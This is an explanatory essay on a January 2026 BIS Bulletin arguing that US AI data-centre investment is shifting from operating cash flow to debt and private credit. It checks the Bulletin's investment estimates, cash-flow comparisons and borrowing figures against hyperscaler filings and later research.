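# The BIS analysis of AI investment moving from cash flow to debt

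## What the BIS published and the finance terms it uses

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models takes data centres, which are large buildings full of servers and chips, with the networking, cooling and power supply to keep them going. The American technology companies that build most of these centres used to pay for much of the work from the cash their businesses earned. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argued that the sums had grown too large for this to continue. The companies would have to borrow, they argued, and specialised private funds would supply a growing part of the loans.

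The BIS, based in Basel, Switzerland, works for the world's central banks. Its stated purpose is to help them pursue monetary and financial stability through international cooperation. It hosts committees that set standards for banks, provides banking services, collects statistics and publishes research. Fortune (2026) calls it the financial system's "most authoritative watchdog". It does have that standing, but "watchdog" is a little misleading because the BIS does not supervise technology companies or the funds that lend to them.

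*Financing the AI boom* ("the Bulletin" below), dated 7 January 2026, is number 120 in the BIS Bulletins series. Bulletins are short notes on current events in banking, markets and the wider economy, mostly by BIS staff. This one is six pages long, and its authors thank the BIS's chief, Pablo Hernández de Cos, among others, for comments. But like every Bulletin, it carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks. Headlines tend to omit this distinction. The Business Times, for example, attributed a study by one BIS economist to "the BIS" in *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust*.

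Aldasoro and colleagues open with three takeaways:

- AI investment is surging, both in dollars and as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year), and it accounts for a substantial share of current economic growth.
- The investment that firms expect to need will require them to move from operating cash flow to debt, with private credit playing a rapidly increasing role.
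- The risks to the economy and to financial stability appear moderate, but the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations, and share prices have run far ahead of what debt prices imply.

Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom*, a trade-press report on the Bulletin, presented it as a warning that the risks may be greater than people had thought because some of the borrowing is hidden. The Bulletin supports both this reading and a milder one. Its overall judgement is "moderate", but it lists hidden borrowing among the reasons a collapse could do more damage than earlier ones.

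### The finance terms, through one invented company

Suppose a company called Harbour rents out computing power from its own data centres. In its first year, customers pay it $100 billion, and it pays out $60 billion for wages, electricity, interest, taxes and other running costs. The remaining $40 billion is its **operating cash flow**, the cash the business brings in before it buys long-lived assets. Harbour then spends $30 billion on buildings, servers and chips, which is its **capital expenditure**, or capex. Operating cash flow minus capex is **free cash flow**. Harbour has $10 billion of it, which it can pay to shareholders, use to repay debt or keep.

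In the second year Harbour builds much faster. Its operating cash flow grows to $50 billion, but its capex jumps to $70 billion, so its free cash flow is now minus $20 billion. Harbour could cover the shortfall from savings or by selling new shares, but it borrows the money instead.

| $ billion | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 50 |
| Capital expenditure | 30 | 70 |
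| Free cash flow | 10 | −20 |
| Debt at year-end | 20 | 40 |
| Total assets at year-end | 200 | 250 |
| Leverage (debt divided by assets) | 10% | 16% |

**Leverage** is the extent to which a company pays for its assets with borrowed money. Aldasoro and colleagues measure it as total debt divided by total assets. Harbour's assets grow by $50 billion rather than $70 billion because its older equipment loses $20 billion of value during the year. Accountants charge that loss of value (depreciation) against profit and spread the cost of the new equipment over the years to come. Harbour therefore reports a profit of about $30 billion in a year in which it ran $20 billion short of cash. A company can be very profitable and still need to borrow, and Aldasoro and colleagues see the big AI builders approaching roughly that position.

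Harbour raises its $20 billion by selling **bonds**. A bond is a tradable promise to pay interest at fixed intervals and to return the sum borrowed on a set date. If Harbour has to offer 5% a year on a ten-year bond while the US government pays 4%, its **credit spread** is the difference, 1 percentage point. Investors ask for the extra interest mainly because Harbour might fail to repay. On $20 billion, the spread costs Harbour $200 million a year, out of a total interest bill of $1 billion. When investors worry more about a borrower, its spread usually widens.

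In **private credit**, a fund collects money from institutions, typically locks it in for around four to eight years, and lends it to companies in directly negotiated deals. The fund usually keeps each loan until the borrower repays it, so outsiders rarely see a market price. Most borrowers are small or medium-sized firms. They get speed, certainty, conditions tailored to their case and a lender with whom they can renegotiate. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that this flexibility suits data centres, where construction can run late, power may not be available and a single tenant may pay most of the rent. They measure the spread on private loans over a short-term rate at which financial institutions lend to one another or lend with government bonds as security, not over the ten-year government bond yield, so their figure is not directly comparable with Harbour's 1 point.

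Suppose Harbour wants another data centre, costing $10 billion, but does not want the debt in its own accounts. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes the usual method. Harbour and a group of investors set up a **special-purpose vehicle**, a separate company that exists to own the centre. The owners put in $2 billion, with Harbour as a minority shareholder, and private credit funds lend the vehicle the other $8 billion. Harbour leases the centre for fifteen years at $1 billion a year, and the vehicle pays its lenders out of the rent.

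Harbour's reported debt is still $40 billion. Adding the vehicle's loan and data centre to Harbour's accounts would raise its leverage from 16% to about 18%. Harbour has also promised to pay $15 billion in rent. While the centre is under construction, that promise appears only in the notes to Harbour's accounts, as an **uncommenced lease**. It is an **off-balance-sheet obligation**, a binding promise to pay that Harbour does not record among its liabilities. Once the centre opens, US accounting rules generally require Harbour to record the lease, but the vehicle's loan remains in the vehicle's accounts. Harbour may also have given the lenders guarantees, which cost it nothing unless something goes wrong.

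### The argument as a chain

The Bulletin makes five connected claims: AI investment is large; the companies building AI are running short of cash to fund it; they are borrowing to cover the shortfall; private credit supplies a growing part of that debt; and financial stability then depends on whether AI earns what investors expect. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

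The claim that AI investment is large is based on data and one sizeable assumption. Aldasoro and colleagues cover only the United States, one of the few places with detailed enough statistics, and take spending on data centre construction from the US Census Bureau. They estimate spending on the equipment inside the buildings by multiplying the construction figure by three, a rule of thumb from the consultancy McKinsey. Their figures for the next five years are projections based on scenarios from McKinsey and the International Energy Agency.

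To show a shortage of cash, the authors use the accounts of five **hyperscalers**, companies that run very large data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capex has risen steeply, both in dollars and relative to revenue, but it is less clear that they are short of cash. The authors write that free cash flow has dwindled "in some cases" and has recently been smaller than capex. But free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for its capex, so it can be the smaller of the two even when the company doesn't need to borrow. This was true of Harbour in the first year, when its free cash flow was $10 billion and its capex $30 billion. Free cash flow below capex is a sign of strain, but it doesn't show that the money has run out. The case for a shortage depends mostly on investment still to come.

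The Bulletin supports its claim that a cash shortage leads to debt mainly with reasoning. The authors argue that selling shares is a poor alternative because AI valuations are volatile, the periods in which companies can sell new stock are short, and new shares dilute existing owners. Borrowing spreads the cost over the life of the asset. This is sensible corporate finance, but the Bulletin contains no data series for the hyperscalers' bond sales, only a remark in brackets that issuance is reportedly at a record. It is also inconsistent about timing, since the takeaways describe a shift that investment needs "will require", while the introduction describes one already under way. That doubt was gone by July, when *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) stated that shrinking free cash flow had "prompted a shift to debt financing" and named the bond market and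 private credit as the two main sources of that financing.

The Bulletin's private credit figures up to 2025 are loan data from PitchBook, a commercial database. Its estimate for 2030 is an extrapolation that assumes lending will grow along with projected AI investment. The Bulletin also changes what it means by "AI firms", from the five hyperscalers in the cash flow analysis to any company that PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology in the private credit analysis. A rise in loans to companies in those categories therefore does not establish that Amazon or Meta is covering a shortfall with private credit. Smaller firms, which never had much cash of their own, may be doing most of the borrowing.

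The last link, from debt to stability, is conditional because nobody can yet observe the earnings of 2030. Aldasoro and colleagues find that private lenders charge AI companies about the same spread as other borrowers, while shareholders value AI companies as if exceptional profits were coming. From this they conclude that either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits. They also compare the boom with earlier investment booms and find it fairly small relative to the economy, which is a large part of why they call the risks moderate.

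### Later BIS work on the subject

The BIS and its economists kept returning to AI finance during 2026, and they sounded more worried as the year went on. In September Frank Smets, who heads the BIS's monetary and economic department, told reporters that the rapid increase in debt and leverage was what concerned it most in this area. He added that he saw "no signs of stress" overall, according to The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability*. The main publications after the Bulletin are these:

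- **16 March 2026:** The BIS's *Quarterly Review* included the box on hyperscalers' bonds and special-purpose vehicles, whose authors call the vehicles' debt "shadow borrowing".
- **28 June 2026:** The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, which the BIS (2026) describes in its press release as its flagship economic report, named the sustainability of AI investment among the pressure points in the world economy.
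- **14 July 2026:** Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul's working paper *The AI investment race* (2026) modelled the boom as a contest in which firms invest too much, partly with debt and partly through circular financing, where a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products.
- **28 July 2026:** Bulletin 130, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, set the borrowing within a wider account of what AI means for central banks.
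- **14 September 2026:** The next *Quarterly Review* to take up AI finance reported growing caution among investors, a change that credit markets had only partly reflected, as Smets put it in Boursorama's *Les marchés du crédit ne reflètent que partiellement la baisse d'appétit*.
- **27 October 2026:** Bulletin 140, by Eren (2026), *Building AI on credit*, dealt with the rising share of AI capex that companies finance through long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

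## Measuring how much is invested in AI

No official statistic records investment in AI. The American national accounts have no line for it, as three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore build their own figure in four steps:

1. They take spending on data centre construction from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of building projects and asks the managers how much work they completed each month.
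2. They multiply that figure by three, following McKinsey's rule of thumb, to estimate spending on servers, networking gear and other IT equipment.
3. They add the Census figure for the construction of factories that make computers, electronics and electrical goods. This covers the buildings only, with no allowance for the machinery inside.
4. For a wider total, they add software and all other IT equipment. To avoid counting servers twice, they subtract their own estimate of data centre equipment from the IT equipment in the national accounts.

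By mid-2025, investment in data centres and factories together came to about 1% of US GDP. With software and other IT equipment, the total was 5%, higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom in 2000.

The 5% figure doesn't depend on the threefold rule, because the rule only moves spending from "other IT equipment" to data centres, and the figure includes both. But it also includes office laptops and ordinary business software, so it is a poor measure of AI investment. The 1% figure is a better measure, but it depends a good deal on the rule.

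### Is three the right multiple?

US GDP was near $30 trillion in mid-2025. Aldasoro and colleagues put investment in data centres alone at 0.5% of that, or $150 billion a year, which by their rule means $37.5 billion of construction and $112.5 billion of equipment. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, by Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2025), gives a similar figure for construction, about $40 billion a year in the first half of 2025. The other half of the headline 1% is factories, and not everything they make goes into data centres.

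If equipment cost only twice as much as construction, data centre spending in mid-2025 would have been about $113 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. At four times, it would have been $188 billion, or 0.6%. The headline figure would move between roughly 0.9% and 1.1%, so the assumed ratio made little difference in 2025, but it matters more now that construction spending is much larger.

Estimates of data centre costs suggest that spending on equipment is less than three times spending on construction. Brandsaas and colleagues used official spending data for 2024 to split investment into 30% structures and 70% equipment, a ratio of about 2.3. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) priced a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the IT system. The IT system therefore costs 2.5 times as much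 as the facility, or 2.2 times as much as the facility and power infrastructure together.

The multiple appears higher in the national accounts for 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) adds up spending on data centre construction, computers and communications equipment and counts only the amount above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this excess was 1.3% of GDP, or about $430 billion a year. Construction accounted for at most about $90 billion of that. It reached $105 billion only in October and, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*, had grown by at least 8% in each of the previous five months. That leaves about $340 billion for equipment, nearly four times the amount for construction.

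Some of this equipment has nothing to do with AI, because any unusual rise in purchases of laptops or telecoms gear would also count. Rising prices are probably another reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have become more expensive, which a fixed multiple doesn't capture. A fixed multiple also ignores the delay between constructing a building and equipping it, so when construction is rising fast, the Bulletin's method counts some servers before anyone has bought them. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it. A multiple between two and four seems defensible, and three is a reasonable middle value, although it hasn't been measured.

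### What the investment adds to growth

Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. Suppose data centre spending in a $30 trillion economy rises from $100 billion to $220 billion in a year. The extra $120 billion adds 0.4 percentage points to that year's growth. If spending then stays at $220 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year.

Aldasoro and colleagues find that spending on data centres and on chip and electronics factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth over the three years after 2022. They attribute almost half of growth in recent quarters to IT investment of all kinds. The 0.4 figure looks a little high, because over three years it adds up to 1.2% of GDP, while spending on the data centres and factories had reached only about 1%. Rounding and GDP growth over the period could explain part of the gap.

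Imports are a bigger problem. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, the national accounts add $100 million of investment and subtract $100 million of imports, and GDP doesn't change. The Bulletin's figure counts the investment without subtracting the imports. The Bulletin acknowledges in a footnote that the figure "may overstate the net contribution" for this reason, but doesn't correct for it.

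Brandsaas and colleagues subtract imports. They treat structures, which make up 30% of data centre investment, as entirely domestic and assume that American companies import 80% of the equipment, so domestic equipment makes up another 14%. Only 44% of the investment then counts towards American output, and its contribution to growth in 2025 falls from 0.41 percentage points to 0.18. The same adjustment would reduce the Bulletin's 0.4 somewhat less, because that figure includes factory buildings, which mostly use domestic labour and materials.

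Furman goes further in his November 2026 estimate. He assumes that imports supply 75% of the extra investment (close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction). The extra investment is 1.3% of GDP, so the quarter supplied domestically is a little over 0.3%. Furman gets much the same answer from the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, in which the central bank responds to extra demand by raising interest rates. By the third quarter of 2026, GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout. That is the total effect since mid-2024, so it is far smaller than the Bulletin's 0.4 points a year would suggest. Share prices also rose with the boom, which encourages shareholders to spend, and including this effect brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is one model's result, and it leaves out any gain in productivity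 from using AI.

Other estimates vary with what they include:

- Capital Economics, a research firm, puts the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at about 0.3 percentage points and expects roughly the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.
- Soto and colleagues include software and power plants. They arrive at about 0.73 points of the 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts took 0.45 points off growth in that quarter.
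- Furman himself calculated in September 2025 that growth in the first half of that year would have been only 0.1% without data centres and information processing technology, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. People often repeat this figure, but it removes the investment without removing the imports that came with it.

A share of GDP growth is also easily mistaken for a share of GDP. CBS News reported that AI-related spending made up roughly 20% of US GDP over a year. By Furman's figures, all US private investment is less than 19% of GDP, so the 20% must refer to growth.

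A company has to pay for an imported server in full, whether or not the purchase adds to American output. The relevant total for analyzing borrowing is therefore investment before imports are subtracted.

### What the companies report spending

Most headlines about AI investment instead use the capital expenditure that hyperscalers report in their accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total for the Bulletin's five companies at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. Sources differ even on the 2025 total, which Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put at $380 billion for the "five largest U.S. technology firms".

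The projection for 2026 looks sound. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $515 billion in the first nine months for the four companies other than Oracle. Their guidance for the full year is $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. To reach that, they need to spend $205–225 billion in the last quarter, and they spent over $210 billion in the third. Including Oracle brings the full-year total above $800 billion, so a total in the low $700 billions covers only four of the five companies.

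These totals are much larger than the Bulletin's data centre figure, but they cover the whole world, while the Census covers only the United States. They also include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon, consistently the biggest spender, puts a considerable part of its capital expenditure into warehouses and deliveries. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

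In other respects, company accounts understate AI investment. They leave out AI companies other than the five, and they omit data centres that a hyperscaler leases from a developer instead of building. Soto and colleagues warn that as leasing grows, reported capital expenditure could increasingly understate the buildout. The Census counts the construction of data centres whether or not they are leased.

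The official data may also have gaps. The accounting firm KPMG compared July's construction rate of about $75 billion a year with hyperscaler guidance of more than $800 billion and concluded that official data probably understate the AI boom. Applying the threefold rule to the $75 billion gives $300 billion, leaving $500 billion unexplained. Foreign data centres and Amazon's warehouses must account for some of it. Some may also be servers that the companies assemble from purchased components, which Brandsaas and colleagues say the official equipment series leaves out. Nobody seems to have established how large each part is.

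Furman's total for data centres, computers and communications equipment is about $840 billion a year before he subtracts the trend. It is close to the hyperscalers' $800 billion only by coincidence, because it covers purchases by every company in the United States, including office computers.

### The five-year projection, one year on

The Bulletin projected that annual data centre spending would rise by $100–225 billion over five years. Adding that to $150 billion gives $250–375 billion, or 0.8–1.3% of a $30 trillion economy, which matches the percentages in the Bulletin. It seems to have divided spending around 2030 by 2025 GDP. If GDP grew by 4% a year until then, the range would be about 0.7–1.0%.

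The scenarios behind the projection dated from April 2025 and were already nine months old. The growth rates are also inconsistent. An increase of $100–225 billion on $150 billion is growth of 67–150%, but the private credit projection uses growth of 50–300% from the same chart.

The fair way to test the projection of $375 billion for 2030 is to repeat the Bulletin's calculation with newer Census data. Comparing the projection directly with the hyperscalers' $800 billion would wrongly suggest that spending is already more than double the forecast. Peck (2026) reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* that data centre construction ran at an annual rate of $105.19 billion in October 2026. The table applies several multiples to that figure and to the mid-2025 figure, taking GDP as $30 trillion in 2025 and about $33 trillion in late 2026, roughly what Furman's figures imply.

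| Equipment as a multiple of construction | Data centre spending, mid-2025 | Data centre spending, October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $113 billion (0.4% of GDP) | $316 billion (1.0%) | $203 billion |
| 2.3 (Brandsaas and colleagues) | $125 billion (0.4%) | $351 billion (1.1%) | $226 billion |
| 3 (the Bulletin) | $150 billion (0.5%) | $421 billion (1.3%) | $271 billion |
| 4 | $188 billion (0.6%) | $526 billion (1.6%) | $338 billion |

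With the Bulletin's multiple, spending has passed the top of the 2030 range in about fifteen months. With the Federal Reserve economists' lower multiple, the increase almost exactly matches the top of the range, and even with a multiple of two it is double the low projection. The five-year projection is therefore out of date under any plausible assumption about equipment, but by much less than the company totals suggest.

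However, October was a single month at the end of a steep rise. Applying the Bulletin's multiple to the rate for July, which is closer to the middle of the year, gives about $300 billion, or 0.9% of GDP. On that basis, the total for 2026 will probably fall within the projected range four years early.

Most of the increase came after the Bulletin appeared. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) puts the rise since the start of 2026 at $49.7 billion, which implies a rate of about $55 billion in January. Multiplied out, that is $222 billion. The Bulletin's figure of "0.5% today" was therefore already out of date when it was published, although the January data was not yet available.

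The factory part of the estimate, by contrast, has fallen. KPMG puts all manufacturing construction at about $170 billion a year in July 2026, down 22% from a year earlier. Chip and electronics plants are only part of that, so they can't amount to more than about 0.5% of GDP. Updating the Bulletin's headline 1% would therefore give between 1.3% and 1.8%, most of it from data centres.

Three weeks before the Bulletin came out, Brandsaas and colleagues made a better forecast of data centre investment, using a database of individual construction projects. They took the plans that developers had announced, assumed from past experience that developers would abandon a third of them, and spread the cost of the rest over typical building times. Their average forecast was an annual rate of about $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026, almost the top of the Bulletin's range for 2030. By the threefold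 measure, spending was still near $300 billion in July, so the average forecast was a few months early, but spending was well within their 5th-to-95th-percentile range of $240–450 billion.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the campuses due by 2032, together with work on later ones, would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That is nearly three times the Bulletin's upper figure, and it assumes that companies build what is now in the pipeline. Brandsaas and colleagues find that investment depends heavily on the pace of new plans. If new plans keep arriving at twice the pace of 2024–2025, their average forecast for the end of 2027 is about $930 billion a year. If the flow drops to a quarter of that pace, investment peaks and then falls to about $360 billion, which is within the range the Bulletin gave for 2030.

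## Checking whether cash flow covers the investment

A company can pay for data centres only with money that comes in or money it already has. The Bulletin's claim that hyperscalers are outgrowing their own cash therefore comes down to an identity, which holds for every company in every quarter:

*capital expenditure + payouts to shareholders + stakes in other companies = operating cash flow + net borrowing + new shares sold + cash drawn down*

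Net borrowing is new debt minus repayments of old debt. Payouts are dividends plus buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. When capex outgrows operating cash flow, a company has to cut its other spending or get more money from other sources, of which debt is only one.

Alphabet's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 fit the identity once a few small items are added. The share sale figures below come from Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). All other figures come from OpenCapital's *Alphabet Inc. GOOG Cash Flow Statement*, which extracts them from company filings.

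| Where the money came from | $ billion | Where it went | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 42.3 | Capital expenditure | 51.4 |
| Net borrowing (29.0 issued, 3.6 repaid) | 25.4 | Stakes in other companies, acquisitions and securities, net | 20.0 |
| New shares | 12.4 | Dividends | 2.9 |
| | | Other financing payments | 5.4 |
| | | Added to cash | 0.4 |
| Total | 80.1 | Total | 80.1 |

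The $20.0 billion is what remains of Alphabet's investing total after subtracting the known items, and the $5.4 billion is what remains of its financing total. The $5.4 billion is probably mostly tax on shares awarded to employees.

Capex exceeded operating cash flow by $9.1 billion, but Alphabet raised about four times as much, $37.8 billion, from lenders and shareholders. The difference is even larger over the first nine months of 2026. Capex was $132.0 billion and operating cash flow was $127.2 billion, a gap of less than $5 billion, while net borrowing was $76.3 billion. The capex gap alone therefore explains very little of the borrowing. Alphabet also put about $85 billion into other investments and $26 billion in the bank. Some of those investments are tradable securities, which are effectively savings, so Alphabet borrowed part of the money before it needed it.

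### What the Bulletin compares

Aldasoro and colleagues don't use this identity. They make three observations about the five hyperscalers as a group, but none is enough to tell whether the companies are short of cash.

The five companies have historically had much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies outside finance. This means that they used to manage without borrowing and had room to start, but not that they now need to borrow. Their combined debt ratio is an average weighted by total assets, so Oracle, the smallest and most indebted of the five, hardly affects it.

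The steep rise in capex relative to revenue doesn't by itself show whether cash flow covers the investment, because companies differ in how much of their revenue they turn into cash. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capex was 40% of its revenue and its operating cash flow was 33%. Meta's capex was 54% of its revenue and its operating cash flow was 51%. Meta spent a larger share of its revenue than Alphabet but had a smaller shortfall, about 3% of revenue compared with 7%.

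Free cash flow has recently been lower than capex. This doesn't by itself show a cash shortage, although it seems to be the observation that bears most directly on one. As Harbour's first year showed, it can be true of a company that has paid for all its investment and has money left over.

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so it falls below capex as soon as capex exceeds half of operating cash flow. But a company runs short only when capex exceeds all of its operating cash flow.

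In early 2026, Microsoft was in the same position as Harbour. Its *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* reports operating cash flow of $46.7 billion in the three months to March and $30.9 billion of spending on property and equipment, which left free cash flow of $15.8 billion, about half of capex. Microsoft borrowed nothing that quarter and paid its shareholders $11.4 billion in dividends and buybacks.

### When capital expenditure overtakes operating cash flow

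The research institute Epoch AI applied the better test to the same five companies. It took operating cash flow and cash payments for property and equipment (capex) from their filings and fitted exponential trends to the data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, the companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

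The growth rates make it possible to check the date. If capex grows by 70% and operating cash flow by 23%, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow grows by 1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38, or 38% a year. For Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together, the ratio was about 0.80 in early 2026 (using a quarter of Amazon's twelve-month total). The time *t* in years until it reaches 1 is then:

*0.80 × 1.38^t = 1, so t = ln(1/0.80) / ln(1.38) ≈ 0.7*

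Counting from the middle of the first quarter, this gives a date in late October. Including Oracle, which was already spending more than its operating cash flow, would make the date earlier, while including Meta would probably make it later. A crossing in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 therefore looks right. Epoch AI's range is similar. Its crossing moves between the second and fourth quarters depending on the quarter in which the cash flow trend starts, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter.

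The Bulletin compares free cash flow with capex, and free cash flow falls below capex once capex exceeds half of operating cash flow. With the ratio of capex to operating cash flow growing 38% a year, that happens a little over two years before capex exceeds operating cash flow itself. On Epoch AI's trends, the companies' combined free cash flow would have fallen below capex around the middle of 2024, when their operating cash flow was still twice their capex.

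Epoch AI also estimated a crossing date for each company. Results reported since then allow a comparison:

| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trends | Latest free cash flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | About −$23.7 billion, apparently over twelve months | As estimated |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$42.4 billion, twelve months to September 2026 | As estimated |
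| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Negative three quarters early |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Negative a year early, but only just |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$19.6 billion, second quarter of 2026 | Still positive |

Oracle's figure is the least certain because it comes second-hand from Tech Jack Solutions, which attributes it to company filings. Amazon (2026) reported its own figure in its third-quarter results. Operating cash flow rose 29% in a year to $168.3 billion, so the deficit came from spending rather than a weak business. The deficit also developed quickly, as free cash flow was still positive, at $1.2 billion, for the twelve months to March, according to Amazon's first-quarter results (Amazon, 2026).

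Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Fast-growing capex only partly explains the third-quarter shortfall. Capex grew 114% from a year earlier, far above the 70% trend, but operating cash flow also fell 13%. If operating cash flow had instead grown 23%, it would have been $59.5 billion, which is $8 billion more than capex.

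That comparison is a little harsh, because operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 was unusually high. Over the last twelve months, Alphabet's operating cash flow grew about 19% while its capex roughly doubled. It still had free cash flow of $19.7 billion for the year, but analysts expect the quarterly figures to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable.

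It is less clear whether Meta's cash flow covers its investment. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.8 billion and capex of $34.9 billion. Its capex figure includes some lease payments that Epoch AI leaves out. Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. A charge reduces operating cash flow only when the company pays it, but if Meta paid at least $2.2 billion of the settlement during the quarter, that payment alone would account for the shortfall.

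The full year looks tight as well. Meta expects capex of $135–145 billion and had operating cash flow of $97 billion in the first nine months. To cover its capex, it would need another $38–48 billion in the fourth quarter, more than it generated in the third, although it also expects higher revenue.

Microsoft had free cash flow of $19.6 billion in the quarter to June, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Cai and Sriram report that it was positive again the following quarter and beat analysts' estimates.

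The five companies' combined free cash flow is roughly minus $8 billion a quarter, using a quarter of the annual figure for Amazon and Oracle and the June quarter for Microsoft. The true figure is probably more negative, because Amazon's position has been worsening. But the shortfall is close to zero compared with capex at the four largest, which was over $210 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's forecast for the group was good, though too optimistic about Alphabet and Meta.

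The group total is of limited use, however, because Microsoft's surplus doesn't pay for Amazon's data centres. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and very probably Amazon and Oracle all needed outside money or savings, and would have needed it even if Microsoft's surplus had kept the combined figure above zero.

### How much the companies borrow

Advisor Perspectives (2026) counts $136 billion of debt issued by the five largest hyperscalers in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Reuters, the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The two sources may not count the same companies or the same kinds of debt. If they do, issuance slowed in the second half, perhaps by as much as half, though a total well above $300 billion would mean a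 smaller slowdown or none.

Advisor Perspectives describes the 2025 debt as financing about a third of the companies' capex. The debt did equal about a third of capex, but "financing" is too strong. Most of these companies still earned more cash in 2025 than they spent on capex, and money from bond sales goes into the same account as money from customers, so one could equally say that the debt paid for their buybacks.

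These totals are also gross, so they count every new bond, even when the company uses the money to repay an old one. Only net borrowing brings in additional money, and it can move in the opposite direction from gross issuance. In the second quarter of 2025, Alphabet issued about $26.8 billion of debt and repaid $13.9 billion, so its net borrowing was $12.9 billion. A year later it issued 7% less, $24.9 billion, but repaid only $3.8 billion, so its net borrowing rose by more than 60%, to $21.1 billion.

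About 90% of the debt Alphabet issued in the first nine months of 2026 was additional, so the distinction now makes little difference for Alphabet. Microsoft issued no debt in the nine months to March 2026 and repaid $3 billion. Totals for "the hyperscalers" therefore reflect borrowing by four companies at most.

The interest is small compared with these companies' cash flow. At the 5% that Harbour paid in the earlier example, $300 billion of bonds would cost $15 billion a year. Alphabet and Amazon had combined operating cash flow of $348 billion over the last twelve months, and adding nine months each for Microsoft and Meta brings the total to $572 billion. Interest on one year's bonds would be less than 3% of that total, and an even smaller share if Microsoft and Meta were counted for a full year. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Oracle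 has much less capacity to take on debt because it is smaller, already has a lot of debt and, unlike the others, doesn't hold large cash reserves.

The companies also do not have to repay most of this money soon. For example, the $30 billion of bonds that Meta sold in October 2025 had terms of 5 to 40 years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Meta to raise $30 billion in its biggest bond sale* (2025).

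What matters more is how long the gap lasts and how wide it gets. The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters figures in which capex at the five companies rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while the cash coming in rises by roughly $340 billion. Combined free cash flow would then be $194 billion a year lower in 2027 than in 2025. Forecasts of how much outside money the companies will need vary a good deal:

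- On Epoch AI's trends, capex would be 38% higher than operating cash flow a year after the crossing. The companies would need outside money or savings for about 28% of it.
- Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an analyst's forecast that the four largest will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That is one third.
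- Morgan Stanley expected in 2025 that hyperscalers would spend about $3 trillion on data centres by the end of 2028 and pay for roughly half of it from their own cash, according to Singh (2025), in *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale*.

The $1.8 trillion probably covers only 2027 and 2028, or about $900 billion a year. If it also included 2026, when the four companies expect to spend well over $700 billion, capex would have to fall afterwards, but Alphabet has told analysts to expect a significant increase in 2027. Spread over two years, the $600 billion gap would be about $300 billion a year, close to what the companies are now raising in bonds. Interest on the full $600 billion at 5% would be $30 billion a year, or about 5% of the $572 billion above.

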